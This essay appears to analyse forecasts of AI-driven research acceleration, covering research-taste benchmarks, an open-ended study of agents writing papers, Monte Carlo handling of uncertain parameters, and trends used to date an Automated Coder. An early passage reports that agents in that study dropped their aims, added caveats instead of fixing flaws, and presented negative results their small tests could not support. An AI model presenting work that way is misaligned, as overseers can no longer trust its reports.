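Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84x, but it did much worse on whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave an agent running Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of AI credits and access to chips to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers, gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

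The agents did all the engineering without help, and some of the research directions they proposed impressed the reviewers. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both runs ended with more than half the AI credits unspent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use them.

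TasteVal removes many of the decisions that went wrong in the open-ended study. The AI can't stop until it has used up its budget, and after each submission it gets a score that shows whether its approach is working, so it never has to decide whether a question has been answered well enough. But the AIs handled noise poorly in both settings. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated its experiments in TasteVal, and the agents in the open-ended study presented negative results from tests too small to support them.

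Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, since an AI that wrote an acceptable paper 78% of the time would still fail both about one time in twenty. The low scores are stronger evidence than the number of failures. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol also made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the projects. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result is also slightly out of date, since Opus 5.5's multiplier on TasteVal is nearly three times Opus 4.8's.

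How much this matters for forecasts depends on how much of AI progress comes from problems with a clear score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and they want to include people who disagree with them in future studies. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they argue that AIs can't bring about explosive progress by working only on such problems. But they expect fast progress in making existing AI systems more efficient, because efficiency is easy to check. In the AI Futures Model, taste speeds up progress in software efficiency. TasteVal covers much of the relevant skill if most efficiency gains come from a long series of measurable improvements, but the open-ended study is the better guide if they depend on occasional new methods that look unpromising at first.

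### Citations and acceptance as standards

Other tests judge taste by what later happened to a piece of research. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing which problem to work on) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). It tested whether AIs could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The AIs did poorly, but its developers suspect that citation growth is a flawed measure of quality. Citation growth also depends on how fashionable a topic is and how well known the authors are.

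*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines seven measures into an index for papers in six disciplines, from physics to finance. Most of the ten AIs tested did better with tools for looking up publication data. That makes the index less useful for forecasting taste, because an AI choosing its next experiment can't look up how influential the result will be.

Conference acceptance is no more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI trained to predict acceptance would learn reviewers' preferences along with a good deal of noise.

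Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object to any comparison of AI proposals with later papers, because it rewards an AI for rediscovering the one path that researchers happened to take. They instead require each proposal to name a result that would prove it wrong. This method produced a stable ranking in 1,200 comparisons between proposals by four leading AIs. The differences came mainly from the quality of the proposed tests and measurements, so the method is closer to a test of experiment design than of choosing what to study.

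### Several skills and one variable

The AI Futures Model represents all of these skills with a single variable for taste. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier has recently doubled for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas taste doubles about every 8 points under Kokotajlo's August 2026 values. When they put their own figure into the model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

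They call this an extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes the recent trend continues and that skills outside the test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The 95% interval for their figure, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes the value Kokotajlo was already using.

The assumption about other skills can be checked with the equations for the taste-only singularity. If β stays at 0.315, TasteVal's central estimate means that each doubling of taste takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is roughly what the *AI 2027* model implied. Now suppose that AI gets no better at choosing problems. The outcome then depends on how the two skills combine:

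| How choosing problems and running experiments combine | Doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute | Time for each doubling of taste relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Each contributes half, on a multiplicative scale | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| The weaker skill sets the limit | 0 | taste stops improving |

Multiplying is reasonable if people can keep choosing problems as well as they do now while AI solves each one faster. But choosing takes time, and AI might eventually solve problems faster than anyone can find good new ones, in which case the weaker skill would set the limit. Even the middle case is almost exactly at the threshold for acceleration, so assuming that all parts of taste improve together is one of the most important choices in the model.

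Another forecasting model also left out research taste. Using that model, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated that better AI does not yet make research productive enough for progress to accelerate by itself. With TasteVal's trend added, Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress would sustain itself across most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided that AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending.

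Each test can help with a different number:

| What a forecaster needs to know | Most relevant test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI improves at running experiments on a set problem | TasteVal | Eight short tasks, each on one chip |
| How much taste varies between human researchers | The human attempts in TasteVal | About three experts per task |
| How accurately AI chooses between proposals | TASTE | It measures agreement with experts, not success |
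| Whether AI finds worthwhile questions | SnyderBench | Human graders disagree |
| When AI can complete a project alone | The study by Kirgis and colleagues | Two projects |

The human attempts are probably the part of TasteVal that forecasters could use soonest. Estimates of the ratio between top and median researchers still come from surveys of about a dozen people, while TasteVal's 24 experts worked under identical conditions with the same Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn report multipliers relative to the best attempt at each task. If they also published a multiplier for every expert, modellers would have a first direct measurement of how much researchers differ, although the differences would reflect luck as well as taste because each person made only one attempt.

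TASTE would need more work, because an agreement rate cannot be converted into a speed of research. If researchers carried out a random sample of its proposals, they could compare the projects that experts preferred with those that AIs preferred, and estimate how much more a good choice is worth. The AI Futures modellers could then give the choice of problems its own multiplier and let it grow at a different rate from skill at running experiments.

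Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead helped design TasteVal, which is partly why its unit fits their model so well. Their involvement also means that the test and the model share the assumption that taste acts as a multiplier on experiments. Longer tasks could test this assumption. If an AI with a 2x multiplier on a 40-hour problem also finishes a month-long problem in half the time, a single multiplier is a fair description. If its advantage shrinks as projects get longer and less clearly defined, the model would have to treat taste as depending on the length of the project as well as on the AI.

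## How models combine uncertain parameters

TasteVal's trend implies that AI taste doubles every 3.1 to 8.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To use such a range in a Monte Carlo simulation, a modeller has to choose a joint distribution, which specifies how likely each value is and which values of different parameters tend to occur together.

### Ranges, shapes and links between parameters

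Suppose a modeller thinks a research step will take between one and nine years. The median is five years if every year in that range is equally likely (a uniform distribution), but three if every doubling is equally likely (log-uniform). The modeller has to choose a shape as well as a range, and often has much less evidence for the shape.

Tadepalli's simulation of a software intelligence explosion has only six uncertain inputs, so all the choices are easy to see at once. Growth rates are in natural-log units, so 0.86 a year means growing about 2.4-fold each year. The last column is calculated from the range and the shape.

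| Input | Best guess | Range | Shape | Median of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | lognormal | 0.92 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform | 0.86 |
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | lognormal | 1.93 |
| Share of horizon growth due to software (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform | 0.51 |
| How quickly longer tasks become rarer (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform | 0.99 |
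| How easily research tasks replace each other (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform | 0.42 |

He draws the six inputs independently because the estimates come from unrelated data. That is a good reason to think the measurement errors are unrelated, but a weaker reason to treat the inputs as independent when projecting them forward, since one new training method could speed up growth in both efficiency and time horizon.

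To link two parameters with a correlation of 0.5, a computer can draw two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a standard normal distribution. It uses z₁ for the first parameter and 0.5 × z₁ + 0.87 × z₂ for the second, then converts each number into a percentile of that parameter's distribution. If the first parameter lands on its 84th percentile, the second will typically be near its 69th. This changes which values tend to occur together but leaves each parameter's distribution the same.

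METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, which makes 528 pairwise correlations. There is no data on most of them, so a modeller can realistically set only a few by judgement.

Parameters can also depend on each other because the modeller solves for one of them. In the original AI Futures Model, the curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do has to match today's coding uplift and reach full automation at the Automated Coder threshold. If a run draws a higher threshold, the curve has to be shallower, so the threshold and the steepness are linked even though nobody entered a correlation between them.

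### Why median inputs need not give the median date

Suppose a milestone needs three steps in sequence, and each step independently takes one year with 60% probability and five years otherwise. The median for each step is one year, and the three medians add up to three years. But all three steps take one year only 22% of the time. The median total is seven years, because the typical run has one slow step.

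Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shows a similar but smaller effect. With his preferred value for each parameter, it predicts artificial general intelligence in 2040. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, the median date is 2043 and the mean is 2051. In 11% of the runs, AI hasn't automated the whole economy by 2100, so the mean also depends on what date the modeller gives those runs.

Estimating takeoff time by subtracting one median milestone date from another can be just as misleading. In Davidson's results, the median dates for automating 20% and 100% of the economy are five years apart, but the median time between the two within a single run is 2.9 years. A few runs with very long gaps delay the later milestone without changing the typical gap much.

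Timeline distributions also tend to have a longer tail on the late side. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it projects slower growth in compute and human labour in later years, so a run that falls behind also slows down. A year of worse-than-expected AI progress can therefore make a forecast less certain, because it moves more of the probability into the years of slow growth, where the dates are more spread out.

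Tadepalli's numbers show two more ways for a central run and a central result to come apart. He calculates the returns to capability as follows:

capability returns = (k × s × growth in time horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff)

His best guesses give 3.45, but the median in his simulation is 2.01. Most of the drop comes from k and σ, whose best guesses are well above the middle of their ranges. Setting every input to the median of its draws gives about 1.9. A reader who saw only the 3.45 would think capability progress exceeds the threshold of 1 by much more than it does in most runs.

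The other cause is the requirement that both returns exceed 1. The median for efficiency is 1.07, so a run with both returns at their medians explodes. But in each run the smaller of the two decides the outcome, and the median of the smaller one is 0.99. Slightly more than half of the runs don't explode. (Tadepalli points out that the difference between 0.99 and 1.07 means nothing by itself with data this noisy.)

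He draws the inputs independently, but his two returns are slightly correlated because both formulas divide by growth in research staff, so slower growth raises both. Efficiency returns are above 1 in 56% of runs and capability returns in 85%. Both are above 1 in 49% of runs, close to the roughly 48% expected if they were independent. The shared input matters little here because its range is narrow, but a wider range would have linked the two returns more strongly.

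### Waiting times near a threshold

The wait for an intelligence explosion becomes very long if returns are only just high enough to cause one. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a simple model in which fully automated research improves software and compute stays fixed. If r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, the time until progress becomes infinite in the equations is:

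wait = 1 ÷ (β × (r − 1) × current growth rate of software)

With their illustrative values, software initially doubles every 4.5 months and β is 1.01. The wait is about 17 months if r is 1.39, 32 months if r is 1.2, 64 months if r is 1.1, and almost 54 years if r is 1.01. The wait doubles each time the gap between r and 1 halves.

Li and colleagues then let r vary, with 90% of its probability between 0.727 and 2.094. About 74% of the draws are above 1 and eventually lead to an explosion. Among those, the median wait is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The mean wait is infinite, because draws just above 1 take so long that they outweigh all the others. In a finite simulation, the average wait would therefore depend mainly on how close the lowest draw above 1 was to 1.

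The median also depends on which runs the modeller counts. It is 17 months if the modeller counts only the runs that explode, and about 27 months if the 26% that never explode are included as infinitely long waits. "The median takeoff" could correctly refer to either number, and a forecast that leaves out the runs that never explode will look faster.

These numbers aren't a forecast of AI progress, and the AI Futures Model should have a shorter tail because its compute keeps growing. But it has a milder form of the same problem, since many of its runs are close to the threshold for a taste-only singularity.

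### How much a correlation can change

In the AI Futures Model, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate if β/m is below 1, where β is how quickly software improvements get harder to find and m is how quickly taste improves with effective compute. The effect of correlating β and m is easy to work out under the simplifying assumptions that both are lognormal and equally uncertain, that the median of β/m is 1.26, and that β/m is below 1 in 38% of draws when β and m are drawn independently. The modellers reported that 38% of runs accelerated with Lifland's original values.

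The logarithm of β/m then follows a bell curve centred on ln 1.26, or 0.231. Acceleration requires a value below 0. On any bell curve, 38% of the area is more than 0.305 standard deviations below the centre, so one standard deviation must be 0.231 ÷ 0.305, or about 0.757. If β and m contribute equally, the logarithm of each has a standard deviation s of 0.535, so 90% of the draws for each parameter are within a factor of 2.4 of its median.

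A correlation of ρ between their logarithms changes the spread of the ratio:

variance of ln(β/m) = s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ)

A positive correlation narrows the spread, because a run with a high β usually has a high m as well and the two partly cancel out. A negative correlation widens it. For a run to be as fast as *AI 2027*, β/m has to be 0.49 or lower, which is 0.944 below the centre on the log scale. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives these results:

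| Correlation | Standard deviation of ln(β/m) | Distance to 1, in standard deviations | Runs that accelerate | Distance to 0.49, in standard deviations | Runs as fast as *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 40% | 1.02 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 38% | 1.25 | 11% |
| +0.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 33% | 1.77 | 4% |

The correlation barely affects the chance of acceleration but changes the chance of a very fast takeoff by a factor of about four. Widening or narrowing the distribution moves few runs across the threshold of 1, which is near the middle, but largely determines how many runs reach the *AI 2027* value, which is far out on one side. The full model puts 17% of its runs at or beyond that value, compared with 11% here, so its distribution has more weight at the fast end than these assumptions produce.

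β and m could be correlated positively or negatively. Both describe what happens per doubling of software or effective compute, and nobody can count those doublings precisely. If software has improved less than the modellers think, the same growth in research effort and the same gain in taste happened over fewer doublings, so their estimates of both β and m are too low. This would make the correlation positive and extreme takeoffs less likely. But if many valuable improvements remain to be found, the difficulty of finding new ones rises more slowly and good judgement about experiments helps more. A low β would then go with a high m, making extreme takeoffs more likely.

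The first kind of correlation comes from uncertain measurements and the second from how research works, so a modeller could reasonably include both. They might roughly cancel out, but assuming independence is then a judgement about two opposing effects and deserves the same scrutiny as assuming a correlation of +0.5 or −0.5.

### Early dates and fast takeoffs

The AI Futures modellers correlated the parameters for how quickly coding improves with those for how quickly research taste improves. This is plausible, because better training methods probably help with both skills. The correlation also means that runs in which AI automates coding early tend to have a fast takeoff.

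The share of runs at least as fast as *AI 2027* rises from 17% overall to 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Not all of this difference comes from the correlation. The modellers note that some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. For example, if a project gains a lot from extra coding, AI coders speed up the approach to full automation and keep helping afterwards.

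For planning around an early arrival, takeoff speeds within the early runs are therefore more useful than the overall distribution. In the model, a 2027 arrival is more typically followed by a fast takeoff than by one at the median speed across all runs.

The date of the Automated Coder also affects takeoff directly. A reader noticed that one setting for the time-horizon trend, which should affect only that date, lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to over four. One of the modellers suspected that the later start was responsible, because projected compute grows more slowly by then. To check, he delayed the Automated Coder in two different ways, which moved it to January 2040 and December 2039. In both cases, superintelligence followed four years and two months later. He added that the time-horizon setting also changes how steeply coding automation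 rises, so the date may not explain the whole effect.

Kokotajlo isn't sure that early dates go with fast takeoffs, because he thinks a late takeoff could also be extremely fast. He argues that if the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated a vast amount of compute by then. He also expects the first methods that cross the threshold to use compute inefficiently, which would leave large efficiency gains for the AIs to find quickly.

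Which effect is stronger probably depends on why AI is late. If every skill is improving slowly, the AIs will also be slow to gain taste after coding is automated, and the model's correlation makes sense. If AI is late because researchers lack one important idea, such as a way to learn from much less data, chips will accumulate in the meantime, and the missing idea could improve many skills at once. A single correlation averages over these two situations. A modeller could represent them better by first drawing the cause of the delay and then drawing the other parameters from a distribution suited to that cause, but would also have to guess how likely each cause is.

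### Changing one parameter at a time

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain parameter affects a result. The simplest method starts with every parameter at its median, moves one to the low end of its range and then to the high end, and records how the result changes. The modeller then returns that parameter to its median and repeats this with the next. A model with 33 parameters needs only 67 runs, and the results are easy to read.

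The AI Futures modellers found, in an analysis one of them called basic, that the date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on the time-horizon trend, including how quickly its doublings speed up. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on the rate at which AI taste improves (the slope). The slope has almost no effect on the date of the Automated Coder, probably because AIs that replace only the weakest researchers barely improve a company's taste.

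In Kwa's summary of the analysis, six other parameters can each stretch the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years:

- how far above the best human researcher an AI has to be before it matches top experts in nearly every field
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much better a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's
- how much a project would slow down with a tenth of its experiment compute
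- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour
- the taste of an AI that has just become an Automated Coder

So a forecaster who wants to narrow the range of takeoff times should start by measuring research taste, but even if they measured the slope perfectly, takeoff could still be slow for several reasons. Research on taste would do little directly to narrow the range of dates for the Automated Coder.

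Earlier models are similarly sensitive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), modest changes to estimates of the brain's efficiency can move a forecast based on biological anchors by decades, and the parameters for how much research AI can automate dominate the results of Davidson's model. Epoch AI describes its own sensitivity analysis of that model as superficial. It also published a second Monte Carlo analysis with a more aggressive distribution for the compute needed to automate everything. Unlike changing a single value, this tests whether the forecast depends on the whole distribution the modeller chose.

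### What changing one parameter at a time misses

This method keeps the other parameters at their medians, so it never tests two unusual values together. Near a threshold, that can hide the most important result. The table below uses the taste equations with β fixed at 0.315 and changes two of Lifland's original values, first separately and then together.

| Slope | Taste of a top researcher relative to the median | m | Time for each doubling of taste relative to the last |
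|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.7x | 0.247 | 1.21 |
| 2.5 | 3.7x | 0.294 | 1.05 |
| 2.1 | 4.5x | 0.284 | 1.08 |
| 2.5 | 4.5x | 0.339 | 0.95 |

If only one of the values changes, each doubling still takes longer than the last, but if both change, progress accelerates. An analysis that records only whether taste alone makes progress accelerate would therefore show no effect from changing either value by itself. The last column changes fairly smoothly, so the interaction comes almost entirely from applying a yes-or-no test to a run that is already close to the threshold for acceleration.

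Variance-based methods can detect interactions between parameters because they vary all the parameters at once. A parameter's first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that parameter's true value and nothing else. If the indices add up to 1, the parameters act separately. If they add up to less than 1, the remainder comes from interactions, and a forecaster can remove that part of the uncertainty only by learning several values together.

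In the example with independent draws of β and m, learning m would remove half of the uncertainty about the logarithm of β/m, and learning β would remove the other half, so there is no interaction. But learning either one alone removes only about 33% of the uncertainty about whether β/m is below 1, and the remaining third disappears only when the forecaster knows both. The parameters are the same in both cases, so the interaction comes from the threshold in the second question.

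Tadepalli ran this kind of analysis on whether an explosion occurs, using 200,000 draws:

| What a forecaster learns | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| k | 2% |
| σ | 2% |
| s | 1% |
| Growth in time horizon | 0% |
| Everything except growth in efficiency | 24% |

The six separate figures add up to 61%, so the other 39% of the uncertainty comes from interactions. The five inputs other than growth in efficiency remove a total of 16% separately and 24% together (last row), so interactions among them account for 8%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between growth in efficiency and at least one other input.

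Efficiency growth is clearly the best thing to measure first. No run explodes in the fifth of draws where it is slowest, compared with 85% in the fifth where it is fastest. The figure for time horizon is near zero because capability returns are usually high enough already, so learning a little more about them rarely changes the answer. But if better data showed that efficiency was growing quickly, capability would more often be the remaining obstacle, and measuring its inputs would become more valuable.

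These rankings don't apply to the AI Futures Model, since Tadepalli leaves out any explosion driven by AI with better taste than the best humans. His method would also be harder to interpret there. Sobol indices divide up the uncertainty cleanly only when the inputs are independent, but the AI Futures modellers correlate progress in coding with progress in taste. Learning the taste slope would therefore also reveal something about coding, and the indices for both parameters would count the same information.

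A simpler check uses Monte Carlo runs that the modeller already has. The modeller could sort 10,000 runs into fifths by taste slope and into fifths by β, giving 25 cells of about 400 runs each. That is enough to estimate the share of runs that accelerate in each cell to within about five percentage points. If a steeper slope raised that share much more at some values of β than at others, the modeller would know which values of β make the slope worth measuring more precisely.

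## Choosing which trend to extrapolate

Nobody has built an Automated Coder, so modellers have to infer how capable one must be from trends they can already observe. They choose a quantity that rises as AI improves, guess what value it will have when AI can replace every programmer, and extrapolate the trend to that value. In the AI Futures Model, this extrapolation sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs.

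The choice of trend can matter more than every other parameter. Kwa built his simpler model for METR partly because changing one setting for the time-horizon trend in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures modellers also had doubts about time horizon, and in August 2026 they added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

### Time horizon

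Suppose AI can reliably complete four-hour tasks today, and an Automated Coder must manage tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The time horizon has to grow 500-fold, which is about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the Automated Coder arrives in three years.

That calculation assumes that doublings never speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a reason to expect them to speed up, even if AI doesn't help with the research. Some future AI should outperform people at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. It also seems plausible that someone who can run a one-year project needs to learn little more to run a two-year one. But neither argument shows when doublings should start to speed up, and their rate could stay constant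 until well after AI has automated coding.

Kwa objected to the "doubling difficulty growth factor" setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is harder or easier than the one before. The table continues the example with a first doubling of four months.

| Task length an Automated Coder must manage | Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
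|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 54 months | 36 months | 24 months |
| 10 working years | 89 months | 49 months | 29 months |
| 100 working years | 137 months | 62 months | 32 months |
| Any length at all | never | never | 40 months |

A forecaster who gets the required length wrong by a factor of 100 is off by only eight months if doublings speed up, but by nearly seven years if they slow down. The full model makes the late dates even later because its compute grows more slowly in the 2030s.

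It is hard to tell from the data which column is right. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress in this example.

The required length is also a guess. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one (at an 80% success rate) because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, the AI Futures Project reported. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

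METR's later data support the faster rate. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes much faster growth from 2024 onwards, measured on a revised set of tasks. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Nine doublings would take less than four months longer at Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months than at 3.6 months.

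The horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. The infinite-horizon argument predicts such a bend, but AI that speeds up AI research would also produce it. The AI Futures Model represents that speedup separately, so a modeller who attributes all of the acceleration to the horizon curve counts the speedup twice. The AI Futures Project found a similar error in its own code, which assumed that effective compute was growing at the rate human researchers alone would achieve. If AI already makes it grow faster, each doubling of the horizon takes more effective compute than the model assumed, and its forecast for the Automated Coder was too early. The August version corrects this.

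Another objection is that the tasks aren't much like real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score all of them, that none involve working with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those times were all wrong by the same factor, the forecast would change little. For example, if people really need half as long as METR estimates, the true horizon is one doubling shorter, which delays the forecast by about four months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would change the trend.

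Data from inside AI companies allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours, while METR finds up to 27 hours on its new tasks. At METR's doubling rate, the horizon would take almost a year to grow from three hours to 27.

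Whether the gap is growing matters more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which corresponds to the horizon doubling every four months if an AI's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. A few months of data isn't enough to decide between these results, and staff probably give agents harder work as the agents improve.

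### Coding uplift

The modellers prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. A programmer without AI has an uplift of 1x, so the gain from AI is uplift minus 1. Their simplest version assumes that this gain grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

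| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Required uplift is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
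| Required uplift is 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

All of these dates fall within three years of each other, even though the inputs vary widely. The date depends on the logarithm of the required uplift, so a fivefold error in the uplift shifts it by only a year. A fivefold error in the time horizon can shift the date far more if doublings are slowing down.

The full model uses uplift less directly. Its curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do has three adjustable features: its level today, its shape, and the capability at which AI can do every task. Present uplift sets today's level. A time-horizon or revenue trend would directly set the capability needed for full automation. In the uplift version, the modellers instead choose how fast uplift is growing now, fit the curve to that rate, and see when it reaches full automation. Because the curve levels off above 100%, uplift grows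 faster than exponentially as AI approaches full automation.

Kokotajlo's 20x is lower than the full model's median of 32x because companies can use AI for coding in less efficient ways than the model assumes. But it isn't obvious how either number relates to being able to fire every programmer. One reader of the update objected that if AI multiplies what programmers do, a company with no programmers still gets nothing, however large the multiplier is. The model's equations support this objection. In them, coding labour already rises 32-fold when AI does 90% of the tasks, so a company could measure a 32x uplift while still depending on people for the other 10%. Evidence that AI can finish whole projects unaided would help rule this out.

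Halstead has a related worry that AI's reliability, rather than its technical skill, may become the main obstacle, since programmers have to check the work of an AI that reasons badly or doesn't try to do what they want. Today's uplift already reflects these problems to some extent. But if technical skill improves faster than reliability, the uplift trend could slow just before the Automated Coder.

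### How much AI speeds up research now

Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between very different figures. METR's study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a geometric mean of 4x in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

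Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for how fast uplift is growing. The reported figure rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The modellers lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newer AI, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement.

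He argues that exaggeration by employees wouldn't affect the growth rate unless it was getting worse. That is true if they exaggerate the gain (the uplift minus 1) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by a constant factor. If they overstated the uplift by 20% each time, the true values would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and the gain would have doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two. Small errors have large effects when uplift is close to 1x, so the first survey is a poor basis for estimating a growth rate. Its figure was also a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second figure was a geometric mean.

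Other surveys give slower growth. METR (2026) asked technical staff how much AI tools changed the value of their work. They recalled 1.3x for March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The gain over 1x doubled about every seven months in the first year, but by their forecast the next doubling will take about 20 months. Starting from a present uplift of 2x, the Automated Coder would be 29 months away at the first rate and about seven years away at the second. However, these figures are for value, and the same people reported a median speedup of 3x. METR's employees gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

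METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Records of actual work avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x under every standard economic model he tried, provided that each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, so the average line may well be less useful.

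In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research labour would become about 1.35 times as productive. Since AI also helps with work that people lead, the true figure is probably higher. The implied gain doubled more than five times in six months, mostly because it started so close to zero. The estimate also relies on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models.

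METR's November report on Anthropic measured the company's progress instead of asking staff about their productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had access to internal data for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

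A speedup in progress is much harder to achieve than the same speedup in coding. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for 1.7x of the speedup in progress. If coding and experiment compute have equal weight in the AI Futures Model and AI helps only with coding, coding labour would have to rise about ninefold to make research 1.7 times as fast. Some of the speedup probably comes from choosing better experiments, but 2x now looks low for the present coding uplift, at least for Anthropic.

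Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes weaknesses in the report. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. In informal polls, staff reported being up to 12 times as fast with the latest model, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Under the simple uplift formula, a 12x speedup would put the Automated Coder about four months away.

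### Revenue

Revenue is a useful trend to extrapolate because it reflects what customers pay for AI's abilities. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project described a simple version of this method. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The modellers gave this method some weight but thought it was unclear how much revenue would correspond to general AI.

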